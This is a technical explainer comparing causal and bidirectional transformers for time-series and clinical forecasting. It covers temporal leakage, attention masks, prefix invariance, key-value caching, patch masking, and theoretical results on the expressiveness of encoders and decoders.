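# Bidirectional and causal transformers for forecasting: what each may use at the forecast point

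## Forecast points, available information and the two attention patterns

A transformer is a neural network for sequences, such as the words of a sentence, the monthly sales of a shop or the entries in a patient's chart. Its main component, attention, combines information from different positions in the sequence. The attention mask determines which positions each position can draw on, and it has two standard forms. A causal mask limits each position to itself and earlier positions, while a bidirectional mask lets each position draw on the whole sequence. Nearly all large language models are causal, while bidirectional models suit classification and labelling, as Singh notes in *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026).

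Forecasters use both bidirectional and causal transformers. A forecast may use only what the forecaster could have known at the time, a constraint that someone building a spam filter can mostly ignore. A mask that lets the model attend to later positions breaks this rule only if those positions contain information that was unavailable at the forecast point.

### The forecast point

*Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes NYUTron, a bidirectional model with 109 million parameters, and its use at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York. When a physician signs a discharge note, the software passes the text to NYUTron, which returns a probability that the patient will be readmitted within 30 days. In a live trial from January to April 2022, 3,271 of 29,286 discharges (11.17%) were followed by readmission within 30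 days. NYUTron flagged 82% of these cases, but only about one in five of its flags was correct. Its AUC was 78.7%, which means that if one patient who returned is compared with one who did not, the model gives the returning patient the higher risk about 79% of the time.

The forecast point is the moment the hospital makes its forecast, which here is when the note is signed. The forecast may not use anything that became available later. The available information is all the data the hospital had at that moment: the note itself, the laboratory results already back and the records of earlier stays. NYUTron's designers chose to use only the note, though validity does not require this restriction. Using these data to estimate the chance that the patient will return is prospective prediction, which means predicting what has not yet happened from what is available now.

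Suppose a researcher opens the same chart a year later and asks whether an infection was already under way on the day of discharge. The notes from the second stay are now very useful evidence, and the researcher can use them. This is retrospective analysis, which means estimating, filling in or labelling a past moment using what came later. Jiang and colleagues use "retrospective" differently, for tests on old records in which the model still received only the discharge note but the researchers already knew the outcome. Such a test is prospective prediction run on past data.

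Clinical researchers usually set the forecast point at a calendar date. In *Patient-Level Prediction*, a handbook chapter from the health-data network OHDSI, Rijnbeek and Reps call this the index date and allow only data from on or before it. They give an example of two people recently diagnosed with an irregular heartbeat. The first has an index date of 1 June 2000 and a record of high blood pressure from October 2000, which is too late to use, so the model treats this person as not having high blood pressure. The second has an index date of 1 June 2001. This person's record of high blood pressure from May 2001 counts as a predictor, and their stroke in July 2001 is the outcome to predict.

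The words "or on" are a problem because an entry stamped with the index date may still postdate the decision. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of a benchmark for predicting users' future interactions, uses a stricter rule. It separates the query time, when the model must answer, from the availability time, when a piece of data is first complete. Single events must be strictly older than the query time. A summary may be used only if the period it covers has closed by then, so a weekly total filed under Monday cannot be used until the week is over. These conditions apply to any architecture because they concern what a model receives and when.

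Leakage is any route by which information from after the forecast point reaches a forecast, its inputs or the model's training. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) gives an older and broader definition, which covers any information about the target that should not legitimately be available to the modeller. An obvious case, given in *bioLeak* (2026), is the use of a later laboratory measurement as a predictor. A subtler case is preparing the inputs with quantities estimated from future observations, such as rescaling a series with an average that includes months after the forecast point. According to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a running survey by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had listed 648 papers affected by leakage across 30 fields by mid-2024.

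The dates of the training data also matter. NYUTron reached an AUC of 84.13% on test notes drawn at random from the same years as the training notes, but 80.2% on notes from after the training period. Some of that gap may be due to ordinary changes in patients and paperwork rather than leakage, but only the lower figure resembles what a hospital would get in use.

### Attention and its mask

Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, give the mechanism in full. For every position the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it multiplies the query of *i* with the key of each permitted position *j*. A large product means that *j* matters a good deal for *i*. The network then converts the products into weights that add up to one and takes the weighted sum of the values:

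$$o_i = \sum_{j \in P(i)} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \in P(i)} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the length of a query, and $P(i)$ is the set of positions that the mask permits. For an input of $n$ positions,

$$P(i) = \{1, \dots, i\} \text{ (causal)}, \qquad P(i) = \{1, \dots, n\} \text{ (bidirectional)}.$$

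Nothing else in the formula changes. Programmers compute all the products and then set the forbidden ones to minus infinity, so that their exponentials are zero and they get no weight. Singh points out that setting the products to zero would be a mistake, because the exponential of zero is one and the forbidden positions would still contribute.

### Six months, three designs

The example series has the monthly figures 100, 110, 120, 130, 180 and 200. The forecast point is after month 4, and the task is to forecast months 5 and 6. To keep the arithmetic simple, every permitted position gets the same weight and each position's value is its monthly figure, so attention reduces to a plain average. A real network learns unequal weights, but the mask works the same way.

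| Design | Months in the input | Position 2 draws on | Output at position 2 | Permitted links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | 1–4 | months 1–2 | 105 | 10 |
| History-only encoder | 1–4 | months 1–4 | 115 | 16 |
| Whole-record encoder | 1–6 | months 1–6 | 140 | 36 |

A link is a pair of positions between which information may flow. The causal mask permits 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 links over four months, and the bidirectional mask permits 4 × 4 = 16. Over all six months, the bidirectional mask permits 6 × 6 = 36.

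Only the whole-record encoder breaks the rule. Its output of 140 at position 2 already includes the jump in months 5 and 6, which the forecaster is supposed to predict. The history-only encoder also lets position 2 use months 3 and 4, but those months are over by the time anyone makes the forecast. Much of the intuition that bidirectional models cheat comes from confusing months after a given position with months after the forecast point.

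At position 4, where the history ends, the causal decoder and the history-only encoder use the same four months, and both give 115. With one layer of attention, the two designs are equivalent at the last position, as Ewer, Chae and colleagues prove in *ENTP* (2024). They differ from the second layer on, because that layer averages the outputs of the first. In the causal decoder those outputs are 100, 105, 110 and 115, which average 107.5. In the history-only encoder all four are 115, so the average is still 115. Both designs are valid as long as the input stops at the forecast point, so the choice between them depends on accuracy and computation.

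The number of links does not determine whether a model is valid either. A history-only encoder may include empty slots for months 5 and 6, to be filled with the forecast, and let each of the six positions attend to all six. This gives 36 links, but the model is still valid because the empty slots hold no observed values.

### Encoders, decoders and the designs in between

The names "encoder" and "decoder" are inherited, and here they refer only to the attention mask. Ewer and colleagues define both as the same transformer, with full attention in the encoder and a causal mask in the decoder. Besides encoder-only and decoder-only forecasting models, *The Power of Architecture* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two mixtures. An encoder-decoder uses one module to process the history bidirectionally and another to process the forecast months causally, with cross-attention letting the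 forecast months draw on the encoded history. A prefix decoder uses a single module, with a bidirectional mask over the history and a causal mask over the forecast.

In the six-month example, the prefix decoder and the encoder-decoder each permit 27 links, 16 of which are among the four months of history. In the prefix decoder, month 5 adds five links and month 6 adds six. In the encoder-decoder, cross-attention adds eight and attention within the decoder adds three. Months 1 to 4 do not draw on months 5 and 6 in either design.

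Developers pretrain time series foundation models on many series and apply them to new ones, often without further training. These models use all these designs. *Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) classifies Amazon's Chronos-2 and Alibaba's YingLong as encoder-only, Google's TimesFM as decoder-only, and the original Chronos as an encoder-decoder.

### Training, patches and the shape of the forecast

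The mask also constrains how a model can learn. In next-step prediction, the model learns to predict each element of a sequence from those before it. A causal decoder can train on three such predictions in a single pass over four months of history: month 2 from month 1, month 3 from months 1 and 2, and month 4 from months 1 to 3. A bidirectional model cannot learn this way in one pass, because the position that should predict month 3 could attend to month 3 and copy it.

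Masked prediction removes the shortcut by hiding the answer. In *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) hide "early" and "worm" in the sentence "The early bird catches the worm", and the model must restore both from the remaining words. With monthly data, the model would restore a hidden month 3 from months 1, 2 and 4. NYUTron learned medical language this way from about seven million notes, with 15% of the text hidden. Its developers then fine-tuned it on discharge notes labelled with whether the patient was readmitted.

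Xiao and Zhu treat next-step prediction as a special case of masked prediction in which everything to the right is hidden. A bidirectional model can likewise forecast if the end of the series is hidden rather than a piece of the middle. The first version of Moirai, a forecasting model from Salesforce, was such a masked encoder, and its developers randomly varied the lengths of the visible history and the hidden stretch during training.

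The number of attention links grows with the square of the series length, so a sensor that logs every minute soon produces more positions than attention can process efficiently. Many forecasting models therefore work on patches, which are runs of consecutive time steps treated as one input. In patches of two, the six months become three positions, and the causal mask over the history has three links instead of ten. The mask applies between patches, not within them. If the forecast point fell after month 3, the second patch would straddle it, and the modeller would have to cut the series there before forming patches.

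A direct model predicts months 5 and 6 in one pass. An autoregressive model predicts month 5, then uses that prediction as input to predict month 6, so an error in month 5 carries over. During training, the model usually receives the true value for month 5 instead of its own prediction. This is not leakage if the training series ended before the forecast point, but it makes the task easier in training than in later use.

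Encoders and decoders can each forecast directly or autoregressively, though people tend to associate decoders with autoregressive forecasts and encoders with direct ones. Shen and colleagues describe decoders that forecast directly, while Ewer and colleagues run encoders step by step, recomputing the whole input each time. Moirai 2.0, a causal decoder, combines both methods by emitting several patches at once and feeding its output back when the horizon is longer.

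### Three views of the choice

One view is that causal decoders are the natural choice for forecasting. *The Few Govern the Many* (2025) describes forecasting with them as pure sequence completion, so the model performs the same task in training and in use. Liu and colleagues replaced Moirai's masked encoder with a causal decoder partly because every position then provides a prediction to train on.

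Defenders of bidirectional encoders reply that restricting the input is enough to make a forecast valid. Ewer and colleagues observe that any sequence model becomes causal if its input stops at the current step. A causal mask then adds nothing to validity and may reduce accuracy. Shen and colleagues found bidirectional attention more effective than causal attention on long-range forecasting benchmarks.

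Encoders that take in the whole record are suited to analysis after the fact, such as filling a gap, labelling an episode or smoothing a noisy series. Because these estimates use later data, they are more accurate but cannot be presented as forecasts.

All three views agree that months 5 and 6 are off limits, but they differ on how to keep those months out. A causal mask may not be enough, since it controls only which positions can draw on which others and does not affect how the data at each position was prepared. Cutting off the record at the forecast point may not be enough either. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, warn that hospital notes can reflect a coming decision even after strict filtering by timestamp. If both designs can be made safe, it is still open which of them predicts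 better, on numerical series and on records of events such as purchases or diagnoses. A hybrid may predict better than either. *Learning from Points and Patches* (2026) tested one that runs causal attention alongside its reverse, in which positions draw on later ones instead of earlier ones. In its forecasting tests, the hybrid held up better than causal or ordinary bidirectional attention as the network grew deeper.

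## The case for causal decoders: every position yields a valid forecast

Even when a causal decoder processes a whole record, including the months a forecaster has to predict, its output at month 4 is a forecast that someone could have made at the end of month 4. The same holds at every other position. Most of the case for causal decoders follows from this property. Training takes less computation because every position in a series provides a forecasting example. Repeated forecasting also takes less computation because new data never change the results already computed from old data.

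### Prefix invariance

Patel, Jain and Bhalla (2026), in *A Masked Future Is Not a Hidden Future*, call the property prefix invariance. Take two inputs that agree up to position $t$ and differ in any way after it. A prefix-invariant model gives both the same outputs up to $t$:

$$x_{1:t} = x'_{1:t} \;\Rightarrow\; F(x)_{1:t} = F(x')_{1:t}$$

$x_{1:t}$ denotes the first $t$ inputs, and $F(x)_{1:t}$ denotes the outputs at the same positions. If attention is reduced to a plain average, changing the month 6 figure from 200 to 260 in the six-month example raises the whole-record encoder's output at month 1 from 140 to 150. The causal decoder's outputs for months 1 to 5 stay at 100, 105, 110, 115 and 128.

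That example has one layer, and real models have dozens. Even with many layers, information from month 6 cannot travel back in stages, reaching month 5 in one layer and month 4 in the next. A short proof by induction shows that $h_t^{(\ell)}$, the list of numbers that the model holds at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, depends only on the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_t$.

Before the first layer the claim is true, because the model computes $h_t^{(0)}$ from the input $x_t$ and the position number $t$ alone. Now suppose it is true after layer $\ell$. The next layer computes

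$$h_t^{(\ell+1)} = g\Big(h_t^{(\ell)},\ \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j\Big)$$

where $g$ stands for everything the layer does to one position at a time, such as its feed-forward network. The query comes from $h_t^{(\ell)}$, and the keys and values come from $h_j^{(\ell)}$ with $j \le t$. By assumption, each $h_j^{(\ell)}$ depends only on $x_1, \dots, x_j$, and all of those lie among $x_1, \dots, x_t$. The attention weights add up to one over the permitted positions only, so nothing later enters through them either. Hence $h_t^{(\ell+1)}$ also depends only on $x_1, \dots, x_t$. The same step carries the claim through every further layer and into the forecast that the model reads off the last one.

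With a bidirectional mask, the sum would include positions after $t$ and the proof would fail. It would also fail if another operation mixed later positions into earlier ones despite the mask. Patel and colleagues therefore require every operation that prepares the inputs to attention to meet the condition. Rescaling a series by its overall average is a common way to violate it. A "correctly built" causal transformer is one with no operation that violates the condition.

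There are two ways to test whether a finished model's earlier outputs depend on later inputs. The tester can change only the later inputs, keep the length fixed, and check that the earlier outputs stay the same, or delete the later inputs and run the model again. The second test is noisier because computers add numbers in a different order for inputs of different lengths, which changes the rounding. Patel and colleagues measured this noise on Qwen3-4B-Base, an open language model, with inputs of about 32,000 tokens. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the full and shortened runs disagreed on the most likely next token in 0.015% of cases.

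### One pass, many forecast points

Ewer and colleagues also prove that a decoder's output at position $i$ in a pass over the whole record equals its output when it receives only the first $i$ inputs. A researcher testing a decoder on ten years of past monthly sales can therefore run it once over all 120 months and collect a forecast from each month. Each forecast is what the model would have produced at the time, provided that its training data also stopped early enough.

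With a bidirectional encoder, the researcher has to cut the record at each forecast point and run the model again. For 64 positions, the causal decoder's single pass uses 2,080 attention links, while running an encoder on each of the 64 prefixes uses 89,440, which is 43 times as many. The number of links grows with the square of the record's length for the decoder and with the cube for the repeated encoder runs.

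### Losses per pass

Training is more efficient for the same reason. It adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far a prediction missed. If every position yields a valid forecast, each one can also yield a loss.

*A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2023) introduces Google's TimesFM, which splits each series into patches of 32 time steps and is trained to forecast the 128 steps after each patch from that patch and all earlier ones. In a single pass, the model forecasts steps 33 to 160 from the first 32, steps 65 to 192 from the first 64, steps 97 to 224 from the first 96, and so on. A history of 512 steps has 16 patches and therefore 16 forecast points.

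All of these forecast points fall on multiples of 32, which would leave the model untrained on a history of, say, 45 steps. Training therefore hides a random number of steps, from 0 to 31, at the start of each series. If four are hidden, the first patch gives a forecast from 28 steps and the second a forecast from 60. Over many passes, the training covers every history length from 1 to 512.

Liu and colleagues explain that Moirai 2.0 abandoned its predecessor's masked encoder because a causal decoder gets more training signal from each series. On a series of $T$ patches, a causal decoder computes $T-1$ losses, one for each patch after the first. A masked encoder that hides 15% of the patches computes losses only on those patches. For a series of 64 patches, the decoder computes 63 losses and the encoder about 10. Each encoder pass also trains only one combination of history length and horizon,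 while each decoder pass trains a range of history lengths. In *MOIRAI-MOE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already moved an earlier Moirai model to decoder-only training for this reason.

The six-to-one ratio probably overstates the gain, because neighbouring forecasts share nearly all of their history. A model therefore learns less from 63 losses on one series than from 63 losses on different series. Moirai 2.0 also falls short of the full count. It reserves the first 30% of each series for setting the scale, which leaves about 45 of 64 patches to predict, and its training hides half of the input patches at random to make the model robust to missing data.

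An encoder can learn from the same 63 forecasting tasks, but this takes more computation because its trainers must cut the series in 63 places and run 63 passes. *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a family of forecasting models from the French company Mistral, explains that under bidirectional attention, later observations change the representation of earlier ones, so the model generally has to encode each history afresh.

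### The key-value cache

Attention at a new position needs the keys and values of all earlier positions. In a causal decoder these never change. The key at month 2 depends only on months 1 and 2, so data from month 5 cannot change it. The software can therefore store the keys and values of every layer in a key-value cache and reuse them each time the series grows.

Suppose month 5 arrives after four months of history. The decoder computes one new query, key and value in each layer and uses five links, from month 5 to itself and to the four stored months. An encoder has to recompute all 25 links, because month 5 changes the first layer's outputs for months 1 to 4, which changes their keys and values in every layer above. In Ewer and colleagues' analysis, the work per added position grows in proportion to the length for a cached decoder and to its square for an encoder. However, the decoder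 needs memory for its cache, which grows with both the length of the series and the number of layers.

Liu and colleagues built a version of Moirai 2.0 with a cache to measure how much time caching saves. With a context of about 10,000 steps and a horizon of 1,000, caching made forecasting up to 4 times as fast. With a horizon of 10,000 steps, it made forecasting 17 times as fast, because more forecasting steps reused the same stored history. These figures compare the decoder with and without the cache, so they do not show how much faster it is than an encoder. The developers have in mind users who forecast a few steps, look at the result and then ask for more. When the user knows the horizon in advance, an encoder can forecast all of it directly in one pass, with little repeated work for a cache to save.

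### Simulating whole futures

A decoder that predicts one step at a time can also generate complete possible futures. The method rests on the chain rule of probability, which for the six-month example gives

$$p(y_5, y_6 \mid y_{1:4}) = p(y_5 \mid y_{1:4}) \; p(y_6 \mid y_{1:5})$$

The decoder outputs a distribution for month 5, and the software draws a value from it, say 150. It appends this value to the series, runs the decoder again to get a distribution for month 6, and draws from that. These draws form one path. Repeating this a thousand times gives a thousand paths, which can all share the cached keys and values of the real history.

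Forecasters can use paths to answer questions that they cannot answer from separate forecasts for each month. Suppose months 5 and 6 each have an even chance of being 150 or 200, and a warehouse overflows if the total reaches 400. The chance of an overflow is one half if the two months rise and fall together, one quarter if they are independent, and zero if one is always high when the other is low. The separate monthly forecasts are the same in all three cases. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that infinitely many joint distributions share the same step-by-step distributions but give different answers to questions about a path. Its examples include the chance that a portfolio's cumulative loss over five days exceeds 5%, and the time at which a failing machine first crosses a threshold. Yet about two-thirds of the time series foundation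 models in its survey produce only single-value forecasts or a separate distribution for each step.

An encoder can also generate a path step by step, though this takes more computation. Some models, such as the one in *PathFM* (2026), generate a whole path without going through it in order. The decoder's advantage is that it can sample paths using only the next-step prediction it has already learned.

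### Why errors accumulate

An autoregressive forecast carries its errors forward, and they can compound over a long horizon. Suppose sales grow by 1% a month and the model has learned 2%. Its forecast is about 1% too high for next month but 27% too high after 24 months. Training on true past values doesn't expose a model to histories that contain its own errors.

The simplest remedy is to predict in fewer rounds. TimesFM reads patches of 32 steps but predicts patches of 128. To forecast 256 steps, it predicts 128, appends them to its input and predicts the other 128. With output patches of 32 steps, it would need eight rounds instead of two. When Das and colleagues increased the output patch length from 8 to 128 steps on a 512-step forecasting task, the average error fell with each increase. But many yearly and monthly series in the training data are too short to fill a long output patch.

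Moirai 2.0 also predicts several patches per step, but its developers address a further problem. The model outputs nine quantiles for each future step, from the 10% level (the value that the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below) to the 90% level. The next round needs a single history, and the obvious choice is to append the median. This treats the median as if it were an observation and throws away the uncertainty about it. Liu and colleagues instead use what they call autoregressive multi-quantile decoding:

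1. Predict nine quantiles for the next step from the real history.
2. Make nine copies of the history and append a different quantile to each.
3. Predict nine quantiles for the following step from each copy, which gives 81 candidate values.
4. Take the 10%, 20%, ..., 90% quantiles of the 81 candidates as the forecast for that step, and return to step 2.

For example, suppose the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for month 5 are 120, 140 and 160, and that the model's median for the next month always equals the current value, with the 10% and 90% quantiles 20 below and above it. Appending only the median gives 120, 140 and 160 again for month 6, as though the second month added no uncertainty. Appending each of the three quantiles in turn gives nine candidates from 100 to 180, whose 10% and 90% quantiles are 116 and 164. If the monthly changes were independent and normally distributed, the correct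 quantiles would be about 112 and 168, so the procedure recovers much, but not all, of the lost spread.

Step 4 limits the computation. Without it, the number of candidates would multiply by nine at each step and reach 59,049 after five. In the developers' ablation, a series of tests that add one change at a time, this decoding reduced error modestly. But it produces only quantiles for each step, not paths, which is not enough to answer the warehouse question.

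### Contiguous patch masking

A more radical remedy, contiguous patch masking, is to stop feeding outputs back into the model. It comes from TiRex, a forecasting model built on a recurrent network instead of a transformer. TiRex treats future patches as missing values (*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, 2026). Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues at the monitoring company Datadog adapted the idea to a causal transformer in *Toto 2.0* (2026).

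During training, the software hides runs of consecutive patches by replacing them with placeholders. *HART* (2026), which describes another model trained this way, explains the sampling. For each series, the software draws a group length and a probability, divides the series into groups of that length, and hides each group with that probability. Neighbouring groups may both be hidden, which makes a longer gap. Toto 2.0 uses groups of up to 16 patches and probabilities of up to 40%, so it hides about a fifth of the series on average. The loss covers all positions, hidden or visible.

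In an arrangement adapted from Petralia and colleagues, the third, fifth and sixth of seven patches are hidden. The output at each position forecasts the next patch. Patch 2 is visible, so the output there is an ordinary forecast one patch ahead. At patch 3 the model has only a placeholder, so it forecasts patch 4 from patches 1 and 2, which is two patches ahead. Patch 4 is visible, so the outputs at patches 4, 5 and 6 forecast patches 5, 6 and 7 from patches 1, 2 and 4, at distances of one, two and three patches. A gap of $r$ hidden patches therefore trains forecasts up to $r+1$ patches ahead. The attention is causal throughout, so the proof of prefix invariance still applies.

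To make a forecast, the software appends placeholders for the whole horizon and runs the model once. Toto 2.0 therefore forecasts 1,024 steps in one pass, where Toto 1.0 needed up to 16 successive passes. Jain and Sen (2026) make the same change in Google's *TimesFM-3*, replacing the patch-by-patch generation of earlier TimesFM versions with contiguous patch masking to reduce delay, compounding errors and computation.

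Khwaja and colleagues found that single-pass forecasts of artificial signals made of several overlapping cycles were generally stable up to about 768 steps. For longer horizons, they offer block decoding, in which the model predicts a block of patches, inserts the medians as if they were observations and continues with the next block, reusing the cache. This feeds predictions back into the model, as ordinary autoregressive decoding does, but in far fewer and larger steps.

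The change also gives up one of the original advantages of decoders, the ability to simulate whole paths. Toto 2.0 and TimesFM-3 both output nine quantiles for each future step, and *PathFM* points out that training on such quantiles does not determine how the steps move together. Simulating whole paths is slower than forecasting each step separately, and the newest decoders mostly use the faster method.

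Training on long horizons also removes history from later forecasts. In the seven-patch example, patch 3 is missing from every later forecast in that pass. Petralia and colleagues avoid this by giving each patch two slots, one for its observed values and a blank one for the forecast. The blank slots can use earlier observed patches, but the observed patches never use the blank slots. This keeps the series complete and still lets the model train on any horizon, but it roughly doubles the number of positions in training.

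### Can masked training be made denser?

The comparison of 63 losses with 10 assumes a masking rate of 15%, but an encoder's developers can choose a different rate. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) describes IBM's PatchTST-FM, a bidirectional encoder that also learns from contiguous gaps. *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports training a version of it with about 40% of each window hidden, which gives about 26 losses on 64 patches. Moirai 2.0 has 45 patches left to predict after setting the scale, so the decoder's lead shrinks to less than two to one.

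Defenders of decoders can answer that an encoder's loss on a hidden gap may teach less about forecasting than a decoder's loss. When an encoder fills a gap in the middle of a series, it can use the data on both sides. In the six-month example, the value for month 3 is exactly halfway between those for months 2 and 4, so a model that averages the two gets it right without having learned anything about forecasting. Predicting the jump in month 5 from the first four months is much harder. Wide gaps make the shortcut less useful, which is why PatchTST-FM hides blocks instead of scattered points. But an encoder's training reproduces the forecasting task exactly only when the gap is at the end of the window, while a decoder's does so at every position.

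A higher masking rate also leaves less context for each prediction. At 40%, the model predicts from the remaining 60% of the window, while a plain causal decoder can use every patch first as a target and then as history. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Moirai 2.0 and Toto 2.0 also hide patches.

PatchTST-FM also forecasts well. On GIFT-Eval, a standard forecasting benchmark, Khwaja and colleagues place it directly behind their three largest models in probabilistic accuracy, so training a model to fill gaps evidently prepares it well for forecasting. The number of losses per pass is a good argument that decoders take less compute to train, but a much weaker argument that an encoder with enough training would forecast worse.

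## The case for bidirectional encoders that read only the history

If a model's input stops at the forecast point, a causal mask does not make its forecasts any more valid. The mask only restricts how the model combines data that the forecaster already has, and defenders of history-only encoders argue that this restriction reduces accuracy.

### Causality from the input

Ewer and colleagues start from any function $f$ that turns a sequence of any length into a single output. Applying it to each prefix of the record gives a causal model:

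$$\mathcal{T}_f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \big(f(x_1),\ f(x_1, x_2),\ \dots,\ f(x_1, \dots, x_n)\big)$$

Encoder-only next-token prediction (ENTP) turns an encoder into a forecaster by running it on month 1, then afresh on months 1 and 2, and so on, keeping only the output at the last position each time. The output for month $i$ can depend only on months 1 to $i$, because the encoder receives nothing else in that run. ENTP therefore has the same prefix invariance as a causal decoder.

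Bidirectional attention gives an encoder no access to the future when the input window ends at the forecast point. *TimeFormer* (2025) calls standard self-attention unsuitable for temporal data because it allows such access, but that objection does not apply here. The objection is better founded in *BrainVista* (2026), which treats the forecasting of brain activity as next-token prediction over a sequence that mixes stimuli with brain recordings. During training, the input includes the recordings that the model has to predict, so a bidirectional mask would let the model copy them.

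### Rereading the past

Suppose sales jump in month 3. At that point nobody can tell whether the jump is a one-off or the start of a higher level, but month 4 shows which it is. From the second layer on, a bidirectional encoder can use month 4 to revise its representation of month 3, while a causal decoder cannot. The decoder can still get the forecast right because position 4 draws on both months, but it has to do all the reinterpretation at that position, using keys and values for month 3 that were computed without month 4.

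Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys*, illustrate the problem with the sentence "the old man the boat". Most readers take "old man" as a noun phrase until the rest of the sentence shows that "man" is the verb. In a causal language model, the key for "man" reflects only "the old man". Their method, CASTLE, keeps half of each word's keys fixed and updates the other half as later words arrive. When the model predicts word $t+1$, the updated keys contain information only up to word $t$, so nothing leaks. CASTLE consistently beat standard causal attention in language modelling at several model sizes. Fixed keys therefore seem to hurt performance on text, though a monthly sales figure is probably less ambiguous than an English word.

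*Modalities Should Talk to Each Other* (2026), which forecasts influenza, reports, however, that its test performance suffered without the causal mask over the history window. It attributes this to the model being able to attend to "future" positions within the window during training. Those positions are in the past at the forecast point, so using them is valid even if it made this model less accurate. The mask may have helped by limiting how much a small model could overfit.

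### What each design can compute

Ewer and colleagues prove that encoders and decoders can each compute functions that the other cannot, even though an encoder has all the links of a decoder and more. Both proofs use a network with two attention layers, each of which takes plain averages and adds its input back to its output.

Given the inputs 5 and 4, the decoder version of this network outputs 20 at position 1 and 17.75 at position 2. To match it, an encoder needs position labels, which are numbers added to the inputs, because without them its last output would not depend on the order of the earlier months. If the labels are 0 for position 1 and 1 for position 2, the inputs 5 and 4 both become 5. Any weighted average of identical entries equals the entry itself, so the encoder's last output is the same whether it reads one 5 or two. It therefore cannot output 20 for the first input alone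 and 17.75 for both. For any other pair of distinct labels, some inputs cancel the difference between the labels in the same way, so no encoder of any size reproduces this decoder exactly.

The converse proof works the same way. With inputs 0 and −1, the encoder version of the network outputs 0 for the first month alone and −2.5 for both months together. In a decoder, adding the position labels 0 and 1 makes both inputs 0, so its two outputs are equal. This proof does not cover decoders without position labels. Both theorems concern exact equality over all real-valued inputs. They do not show how closely one design can approximate the other, which a forecaster would want to know.

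The first proof does point to a practical weakness. A causal mask gives the network some information about order, but an encoder without one has only its position labels, so an encoder for forecasting needs to receive time explicitly. *The Arrow of Time* describes how tabular foundation models, pretrained on tables rather than series, fail at forecasting because they have no built-in assumptions about time.

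### Count3

Ewer and colleagues designed a task called Count3 to show the difference between the two designs more clearly. Given $n$ integers, the task is to count the pairs whose sum with the last integer is a multiple of $n$, then give the remainder when that count is divided by $n$. The two orders of a pair count separately, and a number may pair with itself. For the sequence 1, 3, 2, 2, the sums must be multiples of 4. Two qualify, 1 + 1 + 2 and 3 + 3 + 2, so the answer is 2. Appending this answer gives 1, 3, 2, 2, 2, and the sums must now be multiples of 5. The earlier pairs no longer qualify, but the 1 now pairs with each of the three 2s in either order, which makes six pairs and an answer of 1.

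Every new number changes the divisor, so earlier work is of little use. Checking all pairs takes about $n^2$ steps after the last number arrives. A quicker method takes about $n$ steps, but it needs a table of $n$ counts that it must rebuild each time $n$ changes. Ewer and colleagues conjecture that every method needs either about $n^2$ steps after the last number arrives or about $n$ units of memory for values specific to that sequence length. Their evidence is that the two methods they consider optimal both fit this pattern. If they are right, a decoder of fixed width needs more layers in proportion to $n$, because each layer does only about $n$ units of work for each new number. The decoder can avoid needing the extra layers by writing out about $n$ intermediate results before it answers. Ewer and colleagues prove that an encoder can do Count3 with a fixed number of layers and fixed width.

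Each sequence began with 16 random numbers, and the Count3 rule extended it to 64 numbers. Small encoders learned the task almost perfectly, while small decoders failed. A prefix decoder, with bidirectional attention over only the 16 starting numbers, did slightly better than the plain decoder but also failed. GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 did poorly even after fine-tuning and with the program for the task in their prompts. Llama-3 did learn a simpler version that counts single numbers instead of pairs, so the prompt format was not the obstacle. On a related task with a fixed divisor of 128, the decoder got 99.92% of sequences entirely right and the encoder 99.50%.

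*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a gap between encoders and decoders without relying on an unproven conjecture. The input describes $L$ functions and then gives a query, and the task is to apply the functions to the query one after another. An encoder can do this with about $\log L$ layers and a small width, while a decoder with $L$ layers needs a width that grows as a power of the input length $n$. But a small decoder with $L+1$ layers can also solve the task, as can a one-layer decoder that writes out its intermediate steps. The bound is also very loose. For two layers, it rules out only decoders whose number of heads, head dimension and bits of precision multiply to less than $n^{1/256}$, which is about 1.06 for a million positions and smaller than in any real model.

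These results show that the mask matters in principle, but Count3 has few obvious counterparts in sales or hospital data. Ewer and colleagues' language experiments are closer to ordinary use, and they show smaller gaps between encoder and decoder. Trained on web text, a six-layer encoder reached a validation perplexity of 104.6 and a matching decoder 110.5. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. The encoder's error rate was 39% on a pronoun-resolution test, against the decoder's 44%, and 0.5% on a test of family relationships, against 0.9%. Encoders also learned to add numbers from fewer examples. The two designs trained on equal amounts of data but used unequal amounts of computation, and this comparison favours the encoder. Both perplexities are also very high, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold in a good language model.

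### Learning a relationship from past examples

*CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (Ding, Levinboim and colleagues, 2023) studies a problem closer to forecasting. Suppose the input lists the temperature and electricity demand for each of the last 40 days, followed by a temperature for tomorrow, and the model must predict tomorrow's demand. Learning the relationship from the 40 examples without changing the model's weights is called in-context learning. Ding and colleagues compare prefix attention, which lets all the examples attend to one another, with a causal mask over the same examples.

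Their theory makes several simplifications. The attention layers have no softmax, the step that turns products into weights adding up to one. The true relationship is linear. They also set the network's parameters by hand, so that each layer performs one step of gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts an estimate to reduce its error. With prefix attention, layer $\ell$ updates a single estimate $w$ of the relationship, shared by all positions:

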